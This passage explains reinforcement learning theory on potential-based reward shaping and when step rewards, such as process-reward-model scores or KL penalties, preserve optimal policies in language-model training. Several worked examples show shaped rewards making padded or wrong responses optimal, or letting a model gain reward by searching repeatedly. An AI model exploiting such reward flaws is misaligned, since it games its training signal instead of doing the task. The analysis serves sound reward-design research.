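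The 1999 theorem is still correct. For γ below 1, it assumes that the learner stays in the end state forever and receives γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) at every step. Discounted and added up, these amounts come to −γᵀΦ(s_T), which cancels the extra term. A program that stops the episode on arrival leaves them out. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes the extra term, so no bonuses are needed after the last move. Without a discount, the bonus for staying in the end state is zero anyway, so nothing cancels a non-zero terminal potential even in theory. Grześ notes that Ng, Harada and Russell ruled out bonuses for actions in the end state but did not discuss its potential, which affects the bonus for the move into that state.

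Undiscounted tasks allow a little more freedom in choosing terminal potentials. The expected total bonus is the average terminal potential, weighted by how often the policy reaches each ending, minus the potential of the start. If all endings have the same potential C, the average is C and the expected total bonus is the same for every policy. Grześ derives the same result from a linear program whose variables represent how often the learner takes each action.

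With a discount, giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential can still change the optimal policy, because that potential is multiplied by γᵀ, which depends on the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a terminal potential of −10 lowers the return by about 9.0 if the episode ends after 10 steps and by about 3.7 if it ends after 100, so the learner gains by finishing later. A positive potential would favor finishing sooner.

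The condition applies wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, which can make almost any state the last one. Grześ's rule sets a state's potential to zero when the episode stops there and uses its normal potential when the episode continues. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this as a time-dependent potential that keeps its usual values until the final step, when it is zero.

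The same problem can arise with several learners. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no learner can gain by changing its own policy alone, and potential-based shaping normally preserves these equilibria. Grześ describes a game in which two players can settle for 9 or try to coordinate, which yields 10 if they choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. If the state that ends the game after a failure to coordinate has a large enough potential, say 30, failing is worth −10 + 30 = 20 and becomes a new equilibrium.

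### What a terminal potential of zero costs

Subtracting the potential at the end of an episode can make the reward for reaching the goal negative. If the learner has reached a potential of 5 and the goal reward is 1, the final move has a total reward of −4. The optimal policy is unaffected, but a learner that has not yet learned the values may avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap their potential at 0.9 in tasks where the goal reward is 1, so that the total reward for the move into the goal is always positive.

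*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) raises a more basic objection. If the terminal potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, no matter how close they came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero terminal potentials to speed up learning, without the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

Grześ found a related effect in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and treats unexplored states as having the highest possible value. When R-max plans, each route stops at the first unexplored state, so these states act as endings. If their potentials are zero, shaping does not change where the algorithm explores, however informative the other potentials are. Non-negative potentials in unexplored states can direct it to the promising ones, and Grześ proved that they preserve its optimism. Unlike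 non-zero potentials at real endings, they do not bias the final policy, because a state stops counting as an ending once the algorithm has explored it.

### Bonuses that depend on the whole history

A bonus can also depend on how the learner got to a state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential over the whole sequence of states visited so far, so the potential can reflect which subgoals the learner has already reached. The proof changes little, because the history before an action does not depend on that action.

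Exploration bonuses are harder to handle. Many reward a learner for reaching situations that are new to it, so their size depends on everything the learner has seen in training. They can also distract the learner: *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a learner with a bonus for unpredictable events kept watching a screen of random images.

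They allow the potential Φₜ to depend on anything, including past episodes, and repeat Grześ's calculation from an arbitrary time t:

Q′ₜ = Qₜ + E[γᵀ⁻ᵗΦ_T − Φₜ].

The optimal policies stay the same if the expectation on the right does not depend on the action at time t. Most earlier extensions dealt with the two terms separately, keeping Φₜ independent of the action and setting Φ_T to zero. Forbes and colleagues point out that both terms may depend on the action as long as the two effects cancel.

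They use this freedom to convert exploration bonuses. The learner receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when all of them are deducted. Without discounting, bonuses of 2, 1 and 3 lead to a final deduction of 6. The conversion works only if no bonus depends on later actions. In two small test environments, the conversion stopped the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases it sped up training.

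Discounting increases the final deduction needed to cancel earlier bonuses, because later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 152 when made 500 steps later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a generalisation that can instead deduct each bonus after a fixed delay. A short delay keeps the deductions small but leaves the learner less time with the bonus, and with no delay the deduction cancels the bonus immediately.

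These conversions make the expected total bonus independent of the learner's actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* instead requires only that the best actions stay equally good and the others stay worse. Its method estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, and corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best. Suppose the best action has a task value of 10 and brings future bonuses of 1, while another has a task value of 6 and brings bonuses of 3. The totals are 11 and 9, so the method leaves the bonus unchanged. If the second action brought bonuses of 7, its total would be 13, and the method would reduce the bonus until the total fell just below 11.

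The paper proves that some bonuses of this kind cannot be written in the potential-based form of Forbes and colleagues. This is compatible with the 1999 theorem because that theorem concerns bonuses that must be safe in every task, while the correction here relies on the values of the specific task. In practice the learner has to estimate those values, and Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee assumes training converges to stable policies.

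The paper tested the methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare and a learner without an exploration bonus seldom finds any. The action-dependent correction did better than the plain exploration bonus, but the earlier conversions and the method of fading out advice did not.

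## Why every step reward is a difference of potentials in text generation

In text generation, any step rewards a trainer chooses are the differences of some potential, so they already have the potential-based form that researchers extending the 1999 theorem worked hard to give their bonuses. A trainer therefore can't use this form to tell safe step rewards from harmful ones, and has to look at the total reward each complete response earns.

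### One path to every partial response

The partial responses to a prompt form a prefix tree, in which the only path to each partial response is its own tokens in order. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls such processes history-injective, meaning the current state identifies the history that produced it. Siboni's counterexample is a robot arm, which can reach the same joint positions through many movements.

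Let b(s, s′) be the step reward for extending the partial response s to s′. Set Φ(prompt) = 0, and let Φ(s) be the sum of the step rewards on the path from the prompt to s. The path to s′ is the path to s plus one more step, so

Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + b(s, s′), and therefore b(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This proves the undiscounted case. The proof requires only that the reward for a step depend on the text up to the end of that step and nothing else. The rewards can be positive or negative, and they can come from a PRM, a word count or a random table. They can also favour particular actions, since the text at the end of a step includes the tokens the model added. The proof would fail if two paths with different sums led to the same s, because Φ(s) would then need two values.

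With a discount, the potential has to satisfy γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = b(s, s′). Starting again from zero at the prompt, each new potential is (Φ(s) + b(s, s′)) / γ, which after t steps gives

Φ(s_t) = (b₁ + γb₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹b_t) / γᵗ.

Jenner and colleagues use nearly the same construction for a wider class of graphs. Dividing by γᵗ makes these potentials grow quickly. If γ = 0.9 and every step earns 1, the potential is about 1.1 after one step, 2.3 after two and 1,930 after fifty. The term γᵀΦ(s_T), which goes to zero in the 1999 proof for endless tasks, need not do so here because it equals the discounted sum of all the step rewards.

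### What the form leaves open

Without a discount, the step rewards along a complete response y telescope to Φ(y) − Φ(prompt). By the definition of Φ, this difference is B(y), the total step reward. Using step rewards therefore gives the same optimal policies as using none and adding B(y) to the outcome reward at the end of the response.

The three responses about the cinema tickets show that writing a step reward as a difference of potentials guarantees little. Suppose we use each PRM score directly as a step reward and give no extra reward for the marker that ends the response.

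| Response | Outcome reward | Potential of the finished response, B(y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct in 2 steps | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| B, correct with 3 restatements | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| C, wrong in 6 steps | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Every step reward here is a difference of potentials, yet the optimal policy always gives the wrong answer.

Conversely, a trainer can turn any bonus for complete responses into step rewards, for instance by giving the whole bonus at the last step. Step rewards can therefore produce any ranking of the responses to a prompt. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) similarly observes that in tree-shaped processes, one return can be an arbitrary transformation of another. The paper gives this little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment. This objection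 is weaker for text, where the environment only appends tokens, as every designer knows.

Some papers on language models nevertheless assume that a reward preserves the optimal policy because it is written as a difference of potentials. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model that gives each chain of reasoning a bonus for its quality. The paper takes this bonus as the potential, sets it to zero for the bare question, and states a theorem called "Optimal Policy Invariance". But by the paper's own calculation, the shaping reward for a complete response equals its bonus. The bonus can therefore break ties between correct answers in favor of the better-reasoned one, and if the bonuses are large enough, a wrong answer can rank first.

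*TACO* states that the potential must be zero at the end, but its tool signal is the difference between the potentials at checkpoints before and after the tool call. No later reward subtracts the second potential, so the total reward depends on how well the tool call went.

A definition in *From r to Q* has a similar gap. The paper defines two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(next) − Φ(current), and cites the 1999 result that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies. But if the potential of each finished response can be chosen freely, any two rewards are equivalent in this sense, including a reward for correct answers and a reward for wrong ones. The paper's main derivation avoids the problem because it uses the optimal value as the potential, which is zero once a response has ended.

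### The constant-total condition

A step reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward R exactly when B(y) has the same value for all complete responses y to the same prompt.

One direction is immediate, because a constant total raises every policy's expected reward equally. The constant may differ between prompts, because the model doesn't choose which prompt it gets.

The other direction uses the same construction as the 1999 necessity proof. If B(y₁) is larger than B(y₂) by Δ, we can set the outcome reward to 0 for y₁, to Δ/2 for y₂, and so low for all other responses that their step rewards cannot make up the difference. Adding the step rewards then switches the best policy from y₂ to y₁.

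Restricting R to 0 and 1 doesn't rescue the guarantee in its strict sense, because unequal totals can still break ties between correct responses.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A reward change shifts the returns of all possible trajectories by the same constant exactly when it is potential-based and its potential is the same in every starting state, ignoring changes to transitions that can never occur. They require the potential to be zero in terminal states. In the prefix tree, if the step rewards sum to c on every complete path, the potential starts at −c, changes by each step reward, and ends at 0.

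Their proof also shows that when every complete response has the same total reward c, the rewards remaining after a partial response s don't depend on how the response is finished. Any two complete responses that begin with s share the step rewards up to s and have the same total, so their remaining rewards must be equal. This holds whether the model stops at once or writes another thousand words.

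With a discount, the same condition applies to the discounted sum b₁ + γb₂ + γ²b₃ and so on.

### A weaker test for right and wrong answers

A weaker test is enough for trainers who know that R is always 1 or 0 and require only that every new optimum be correct. Let B_correct be the largest total step reward among correct responses, and B_wrong the largest among wrong ones. If the prompt has at least one correct response, every optimal policy always answers correctly exactly when

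B_wrong < B_correct + 1.

A policy's expected reward is an average over the responses it gives, so an optimal policy gives only responses with the highest sum of outcome and step rewards. The best correct response has a sum of 1 + B_correct, and the best wrong one has a sum of B_wrong. If B_wrong equals 1 + B_correct, some optimal policies give wrong answers, and if B_wrong is larger than 1 + B_correct, all of them do.

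The ticket example fails the test because 5.4 is more than 4.2 + 1. If the trainer multiplies all step rewards by a weight w, the test becomes 5.4w < 4.2w + 1, which holds when w is below about 0.83. At w = 0.5, the sums are 1.9 for A, 3.1 for B and 2.7 for C. The optimal policy now answers correctly, but it always includes the three restatements.

The two maxima are taken over every response the model could write, including those that never appear in training. If response B were impossible, w would have to be below about 0.28 for A to beat C. A trainer who cannot check every response can instead keep B(y) within a range narrower than 1, for example between 0 and 0.5, so that no wrong response can score as high as a correct one. Andre and Teller put the same kind of cap on their soccer scores.

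The cap guarantees more than the test requires. At w = 0.5 the optimum is correct, but C still scores higher than A. An algorithm such as GRPO, which compares sampled responses, would favour the wrong answer whenever it sampled only A and C. To rule this out, B_wrong must be less than 1 above the *smallest* total among correct responses.

*Tev* (2026), which builds progress rewards for long agent tasks, aims for this stronger ordering. Its potential measures progress and equals 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the result, so any passing run scores above any failing one. The paper says it deliberately gives up identical optimal policies so that the reward can distinguish degrees of partial success. Even so, the optimal policies stay the same if the model can pass with certainty, because all passing runs from the same start have the same total, 1 − Φ(start), and the reward changes only how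 failing runs rank against each other.

*SHAPE* (2026) changes the order among correct solutions. It divides the reasoning into segments and gives segment k a discount factor γ_k that falls as the segment gets longer. The sum of γ_kΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k) over all segments is the last potential minus the first, minus a deduction of (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1}) for each segment. At a potential of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95, the deduction is 0.04. Early segments have small deductions because their potentials are low. The paper proves that correct solutions of any length still total more than wrong ones, so a short wrong answer cannot score higher by avoiding these deductions.

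### One end state or many

The 1999 theorem and the ticket example don't contradict each other, because they assume different models of how a response ends. Under the theorem's model, potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policy for every reward. In the ticket example, the PRM scores are also potential-based, but they make a wrong answer optimal.

Han and Hu let the end-of-sequence token lead from any text to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives no reward. If all finished responses lead to the same absorbing state, many paths meet there and the graph is no longer a tree. That state has only one potential, so a potential-based step reward must give every response the same total, Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). The PRM scores have totals of 1.8, 4.2 and 5.4, so no potential on this graph can produce them. They are therefore not potential-based in the 1999 sense, and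 the necessity half of the theorem correctly implies that they are unsafe for some outcome reward.

If each finished response is instead a separate end state, every step reward has the potential-based form, and the restriction applies to the terminal potentials, which must all be equal. Both models lead to the constant-total condition.

The original necessity proof doesn't cover text, because it allows tasks in which any state can follow any other. Jenner and colleagues' version for partly known transitions does cover text. It requires only that, whenever two different states can follow the same state, different actions can lead to them. Text meets this condition because each token leads to a different continuation.

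Jenner and colleagues derived their version by treating potential differences as a form of calculus. In physics, a force is conservative if the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. By analogy, they call a reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same discounted return. They also define a weaker property, finite conservativeness, which requires equal discounted returns only among finite trajectories with the same start, end and length.

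In a prefix tree every reward has the weaker property, because no two different trajectories share both a start and an end. Jenner and colleagues use the integers to show that this property doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. A learner starts at 0, moves to 1 or −1, and then keeps going in the same direction. (Their printed rule, |s′| = |s| + 1, would also allow a jump from 1 to −2, but their argument needs the learner to keep its direction.) At most one path connects any two numbers, so every reward is a difference of potentials. Yet a reward of 1 per step on the positive side and 0 on the negative side affects which way the learner should go. They conclude that the potential must also be bounded. It is bounded for text with a length limit, but the response ends before discounting can shrink the last potential to zero, so a difference in potential between endings remains.

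They also define a local test called the curl. A diamond is a pair of two-step trajectories that start in the same state and end in the same state, and the curl is the difference between their returns. A conservative reward has zero curl everywhere. The converse holds if any two moves out of a state can be followed by one more move each to reach a common state. A prefix tree fails this condition because two texts that differ in one token stay different however they continue. The curl is zero for every reward on a prefix tree only because the two trajectories in each diamond are identical.

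Adding a single end state makes the test informative. After any two different tokens the model can stop, and both routes then arrive at the same place. If one of the two moves is itself the decision to stop, the process simply stays in the end state for the second move. Without a discount, zero curl then requires that, for every partial response,

reward for one more step + reward for stopping after it = reward for stopping now.

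If writing a step and then stopping always earns the same as stopping before that step, all responses to a prompt have the same total reward. Removing the last step of a complete response leaves its total unchanged, and repeating this leads back to the prompt, so every response earns what stopping immediately would have earned. The PRM scores violate this condition at the first restatement in B, where writing the restatement and then stopping earns 0.8, while stopping before it earns 0.

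### Spreading the final reward over the tokens

One family of methods meets the condition by design because it divides the outcome reward among the steps that led to it instead of adding new rewards. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call this reward redistribution. Their procedure spreads the return of each complete sequence over its steps without changing the total, and they prove that this preserves the optimal policies. A given policy produces the same sequences with the same probabilities before and after the redistribution, and each sequence has the same return, so the policy's expected return cannot change.

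The proof doesn't depend on whether the shares are sensible. A redistribution that gives all the credit to the first comma still preserves the optimum, although the model may learn more slowly from it than from a sensible one.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues present potential-based shaping as a special case. They subtract

c = (Φ(s₀) − γᵀΦ(s_T)) / (1 − γᵀ)

from every potential, which makes the bonuses of an episode add up to zero. They call c a constant, but it depends on the last state and on the length of the episode. For responses with different endings, each would need its own c, and the subtraction would hide the very differences that can change the optimum. (Without a discount, the formula also divides by zero.) Their alternative is sound. They add a single new initial state and a single new final state, both with potential zero, and the move into the final state then takes back whatever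 potential the response had accumulated.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies redistribution to language models. The outcome reward is the score that a reward model, trained on human preferences, gives to a complete response. Attention weights in the reward model's last layer determine how strongly each token influences the final calculation. The method rescales these weights to add up to 1 over the response and gives each token the corresponding share of the score.

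Their first formula adds the shares to the original score r(y), so a response receives 2r(y) in total. The step rewards sum to r(y), which is not constant, but doubling every reward doesn't change the optimum. This doesn't conflict with the constant-total condition, because that condition concerns step rewards that stay fixed while R varies, and here they are computed from R. Their second formula gives a fraction β of the score through the shares and the remaining 1 − β at the end, so the total is r(y).

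Chan and colleagues prove that their method is safe by writing down a potential. Their argument for the second formula excludes β = 1, where none of the original reward remains at the end, but the totals show that β = 1 is just as safe.

Because the attention weights come from the finished response, a token's reward can depend on text the model has not yet written. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if each reward depends only on the sequence so far, so this redistribution is not causal. The token rewards still sum to the outcome reward, which keeps the optimal policy the same, but many algorithms credit a token only with the rewards that come after it. If 90 per cent of the attention falls on the first token, a later token that turns a bad response into a good one mostly raises the first token's reward, and such an algorithm misses most of the later token's effect.

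*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring every partial response with the reward model. Each token's reward is the score after it minus the score before it. These differences add up to the score of the complete response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change the optimal policy.

Li and colleagues compared the two redistributions on question answering, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, the average reward-model score was 1.46 when the whole reward came at the end, 3.48 with score differences and −0.43 with attention shares. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with score differences to those of the starting model in 59.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.5 per cent for ordinary PPO and 28.5 per cent for attention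 shares. Chan and colleagues had reported faster and more stable training with attention shares, so the benefit seems to vary with the setting. All three reward schemes have the same optimum, so the large differences came from the policies that training reached.

In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise from the last reward. Even with noise as large as the typical variation in the token rewards, training still did better than with a single reward at the end.

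### Tool results, shortened contexts and merged states

Models that use search engines or run programs receive text they did not write. Their states still form a tree as long as the context records every result, so the sum of the step rewards so far is still a potential. Siboni stresses that a unique history depends on what the state records, not on whether transitions are random. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) likewise defines a tree process with random transitions as one in which each state has exactly one parent and one action that leads to it.

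But the guarantee no longer requires every run to have the same total. The model does not choose the tool results, so it is enough for every policy to have the same *expected* total. Suppose a search finds something useful a quarter of the time. A step reward of 3 for a useful result and −1 for a useless one averages zero per search, so it gives the model no reason to search more or less often. A reward of 1 for a useful result and 0 otherwise averages 0.25 per search, so a model can collect more reward by searching repeatedly. Skalse and colleagues call the harmless kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, and they prove that it leaves all action values unchanged.

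Chance also weakens the test for right and wrong answers. A risky plan might pass half the time and score 0 otherwise, while a cautious plan never passes but always reaches a progress score of 0.9. If the reward is the progress score, with 1 for a pass, every passing run beats every failing run, but the cautious plan is optimal because its expected reward is 0.9 against 0.5. An ordering of individual runs like the one in *Tev* does not rule this out when results are random, so a designer has to compare the expected total rewards of whole policies.

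The full guarantee still holds under the usual conditions on the terminal potential and the discount, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows for multi-turn interactions.

In the process that Chan and colleagues describe, the state is a context window with a fixed number of places, and generation stops when the window is full, so no text is lost. If a system instead drops or summarises older text, two histories can lead to the same state. Suppose a two-step derivation with step rewards totalling 1.8 and a six-step one totalling 5.4 are both shortened to the same summary. That summary would need two different potentials, so the step rewards no longer have the potential-based form. Summarising can even return the model to an earlier state, which lets it collect the same bonuses in a loop, as in the bicycle example. Step rewards are still safe if they add up to the same total for every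 complete run, because that total doesn't depend on what text is in the context along the way.

A designer can restore the potential by storing the missing information in the state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add the sum of the rewards so far to the state when they move all rewards to the end of an episode, and show that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A designer can also allow only one route to each state. In scheduling problems, a program can often build the same partial schedule by placing jobs in different orders. Siboni fixes which machine receives the next job, so each partial schedule has only one history, but the program still chooses the job.

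## What preserves the optimum under entropy and KL penalties

Many trainers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from a reference model, usually a copy made before reinforcement learning. Many policies may be equally good without the penalty, but adding it makes exactly one optimal, and that policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. If step rewards add up to different totals for different responses, they change these probabilities, even when the differences are too small to change which response is best.

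### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where E averages over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so a trainer can charge the penalty one token at a time. The KL-regularised objective for a prompt is

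J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the price of drift.

An entropy-regularised objective instead adds β times the entropy, E[−log π(y)], which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) note in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy has the same effect up to a constant. In text generation, the KL version subtracts this constant once per token, so it matters when responses differ in length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the constant is β log 50,000, or about 10.8β per token.

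To find the optimum, define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the only optimum. Schulman and colleagues give this proof for a single choice among actions, and here the action is a complete response.

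Suppose the reference model answers the ticket question with response A 50 per cent of the time, the padded response B 20 per cent, and the wrong response C 30 per cent. At β = 0.5, the outcome reward multiplies the weight of both correct responses by e², or about 7.4. The optimum then gives A 67.5 per cent of the time, B 27 per cent and C 5.5 per cent. This policy is not outcome-optimal, since it still gives wrong answers, but the share of C goes to zero as β shrinks. A is 2.5 times as likely as B at every β, as in the reference model, because the two have the same reward.

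### Small differences in step reward change the odds

Adding a total step reward B(y) replaces R(y) with R(y) + B(y) in the formula. The new optimum π′ is therefore proportional to π*(y) exp(B(y)/β), and for any two responses

π′(y₁) / π′(y₂) = [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] × exp((B(y₁) − B(y₂)) / β).

With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 in total step reward multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Ten needless steps that earn 0.02 each would create that difference.

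In the ticket example, let each step reward be a tenth of its PRM score, so that the totals are 0.18 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.54 for C. Every correct response still scores higher than the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the optimum nevertheless changes a great deal:

| Response | Reference model | Optimum without step rewards | Optimum with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 50% | 71.4% | 18.5% |
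| B, correct and padded | 20% | 28.6% | 81.5% |
| C, wrong | 30% | 0.002% | 0.018% |

The padded response's share of the answers rises from less than a third to more than four fifths. Wrong answers stay rare but become about nine times as frequent.

The two optima are identical only if the constant-total condition holds, meaning that B(y) is the same for every response with positive probability under the reference model. With a penalty, unequal totals change the optimum for every outcome reward, whereas without one they change it for at least one outcome reward but may leave it unchanged for the one the trainer uses. Limiting the condition to responses the reference model can produce rarely excludes any, because a language model normally gives every token some probability.

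How much a violation matters depends on the range of B relative to β. If the largest and smallest values of B differ by ρ, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(ρ/β). At β = 0.1, a range of 0.01 allows a change of at most about 10.5 per cent, and a range of 1 allows a factor of about 22,000. A low reference probability keeps a response unlikely only when the step rewards are small. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion needs an advantage of about 2.8 in total reward to make up for its rarity, and a long response that earns a bonus at every step can reach that.

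### Rescaling the reward

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves the optimal policies of every unpenalised task. With an entropy or KL penalty, multiplying R by λ changes the factor exp(R(y)/β) to exp(λR(y)/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by λ. At β = 0.5, doubling the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 raises its odds factor from 7.4 to about 55.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore include a scaling factor in their theorem for ordinary optimal policies but not in the one for regularised policies. They note that larger rewards tend to make the regularised policy less random. Chan and colleagues' first formula for spreading a reward over tokens gives each response twice its original score. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged when there is no penalty, but has the same effect as halving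 β when there is one. For the same reason, a weight on the step rewards is hard to interpret without knowing β.

### Soft values

The derivation so far treats a response as one action. The same result holds token by token if new value functions include the cost of future drift. Researchers call them soft values, and they satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

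π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The first line is the usual Bellman equation. The other two come from applying the earlier derivation to a single token, with Q in place of R. The logarithm of averaged exponentials is a smoothed maximum that approaches the highest Q as β shrinks and the reference policy's average Q as β grows.

In text generation without a discount, multiplying a response's token probabilities sums the Q − V terms in the exponent. The intermediate values cancel, leaving R(y) − V(prompt). The product is therefore the response-level optimum, with V(prompt) = β log Z.

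Soft values can differ a lot from success probabilities. Consider again a step that raises the reference model's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. At β = 0.1, the soft value rises only from about 0.93 to 0.98. Dividing this rise by β and taking the exponential gives 1.6, so the optimal policy writes the step 1.6 times as often as the reference model. Keeping only the reference model's correct solutions would make the step more frequent by the same factor, 80 divided by 50.

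Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that when the token formula uses ordinary advantages, the token-level policies multiply to the response-level optimum only if their normalising terms add up to the same amount for every response. Suppose a reference policy chooses equally between method 1, which succeeds half the time, and method 2, which always succeeds. The response-level optimum keeps the reference odds between correct solutions, so correct solutions by method 2 are twice as common as those by method 1. With ordinary advantages and β = 0.5, they become about three times as common, although all correct solutions have the same reward. The normalising terms act like an unintended total step reward. Zhang proves that using soft values instead recovers the response-level optimum.

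### Why potential-based shaping still works

Gleave and Toyer give a short proof that potential-based shaping leaves the regularised optimum unchanged. With the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the soft action value Q′ in the shaped task satisfies

Q′(s, a) + Φ(s) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γβ log Σₐ′ π_ref(a′ | s′) exp((Q′(s′, a′) + Φ(s′))/β)].

The potential Φ(s′) can move inside the logarithm because adding the same number to every action value raises the smoothed maximum by that number. Q′ + Φ therefore satisfies the original soft Bellman equation. This equation has a single solution, so

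Q′ = Q − Φ and V′ = V − Φ.

The soft advantage Q − V is unchanged, and so is the policy, which depends only on the reference policy, the soft advantage and β. (Gleave and Toyer write the proof for an entropy bonus, and a KL penalty only adds the weights π_ref.)

The terminal potential matters as much as before. Without discounting, a difference in terminal potential between two finished responses changes their odds exactly as an equal difference in total step reward would.

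### A necessity theorem for a single task

In Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, the invariance result comes with a converse. They assume a discount below 1 and a bounded potential. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Their theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: adding a potential-based bonus to a task's reward leaves its regularised optimal policy unchanged.
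- Necessity: any bonus that leaves this policy unchanged must be potential-based.

The second half relies on a lemma by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch from 2021, which reconstructs a reward from its optimal policy and values. For deterministic transitions the reconstruction takes one line. Since β log(π*/π_ref) equals Q − V,

r(s, a, s′) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + V(s) − γV(s′).

If two rewards have the same optimal policy, the logarithm term is the same in both equations. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the rewards differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their soft values.

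Under the 1999 theorem's weaker necessity claim, a bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimum in at least one task. With an entropy or KL penalty, such a bonus changes the optimum in every task. This is because an ordinary optimal policy depends only on which action is best, so a bonus can change the values of worse actions without effect as long as they stay worse. A regularised optimal policy gives each action a probability that depends on its exact advantage, so any change in that advantage changes the policy.

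When transitions are random, reward changes other than potential-based shaping can also preserve the regularised optimum. Skalse and colleagues prove that the entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their expected value the same. A search bonus that averages zero over the possible results therefore leaves the optimum unchanged. This exception does not apply when a model only appends its own tokens, because each action then has a single result.

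| Theorem | Objective | Tasks covered | Bonuses that preserve the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, Harada and Russell | expected reward | must be safe in all tasks | potential-based |
| Skalse and colleagues | expected reward | one known task | any that leave the same actions best |
| Adamczyk and colleagues, with the exception above | expected reward minus a penalty | one known task | potential-based or averaging zero over chance results |

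The potential-based form is still not a useful test for text, because any step reward for text can take that form. Adamczyk and colleagues consider discounted tasks that continue forever, so there is no last potential to account for. For undiscounted text, the odds formula is the simpler test.

Adamczyk and colleagues also prove two results about changing a task that apply to the step rewards discussed below. First, optimizing R + B with the original reference policy gives the same optimum as optimizing B alone with the optimal policy for R as the reference. Adding step rewards after outcome training has finished, with a penalty for leaving the outcome-trained policy, therefore has the same target distribution as using both rewards from the start. Second, changing the reference policy has the same effect as adding a reward for the log ratio of the two reference policies.

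In tests on small mazes, the soft values of one solved task served as the potential for another. The shaped task needed fewer rounds of calculation in every case, with a greater reduction in larger mazes. These tests used exact calculation with known transitions, so they confirm the theory but provide little evidence about training on samples.

### The log-ratio of an optimal policy

*From r to Q* applies the soft Bellman equation to language models. Without a discount, it gives

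β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left side is the token's log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the token is under the optimal policy than under the reference model. The right side is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with the soft value as the potential. Finished responses have a soft value of zero, so the log-ratios of a complete response add up to R(y) − V(prompt), which ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as R does. A trainer could therefore replace the outcome reward with the log-ratios and keep the same optimum, with or without a penalty.

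*Adding* the log-ratios to the outcome reward makes the total 2R(y) − V(prompt). This preserves the outcome-optimal policies, but under a penalty it acts like halving β. The potential-based form doesn't prevent this, because the log-ratios contain the reward as well as the potential differences.

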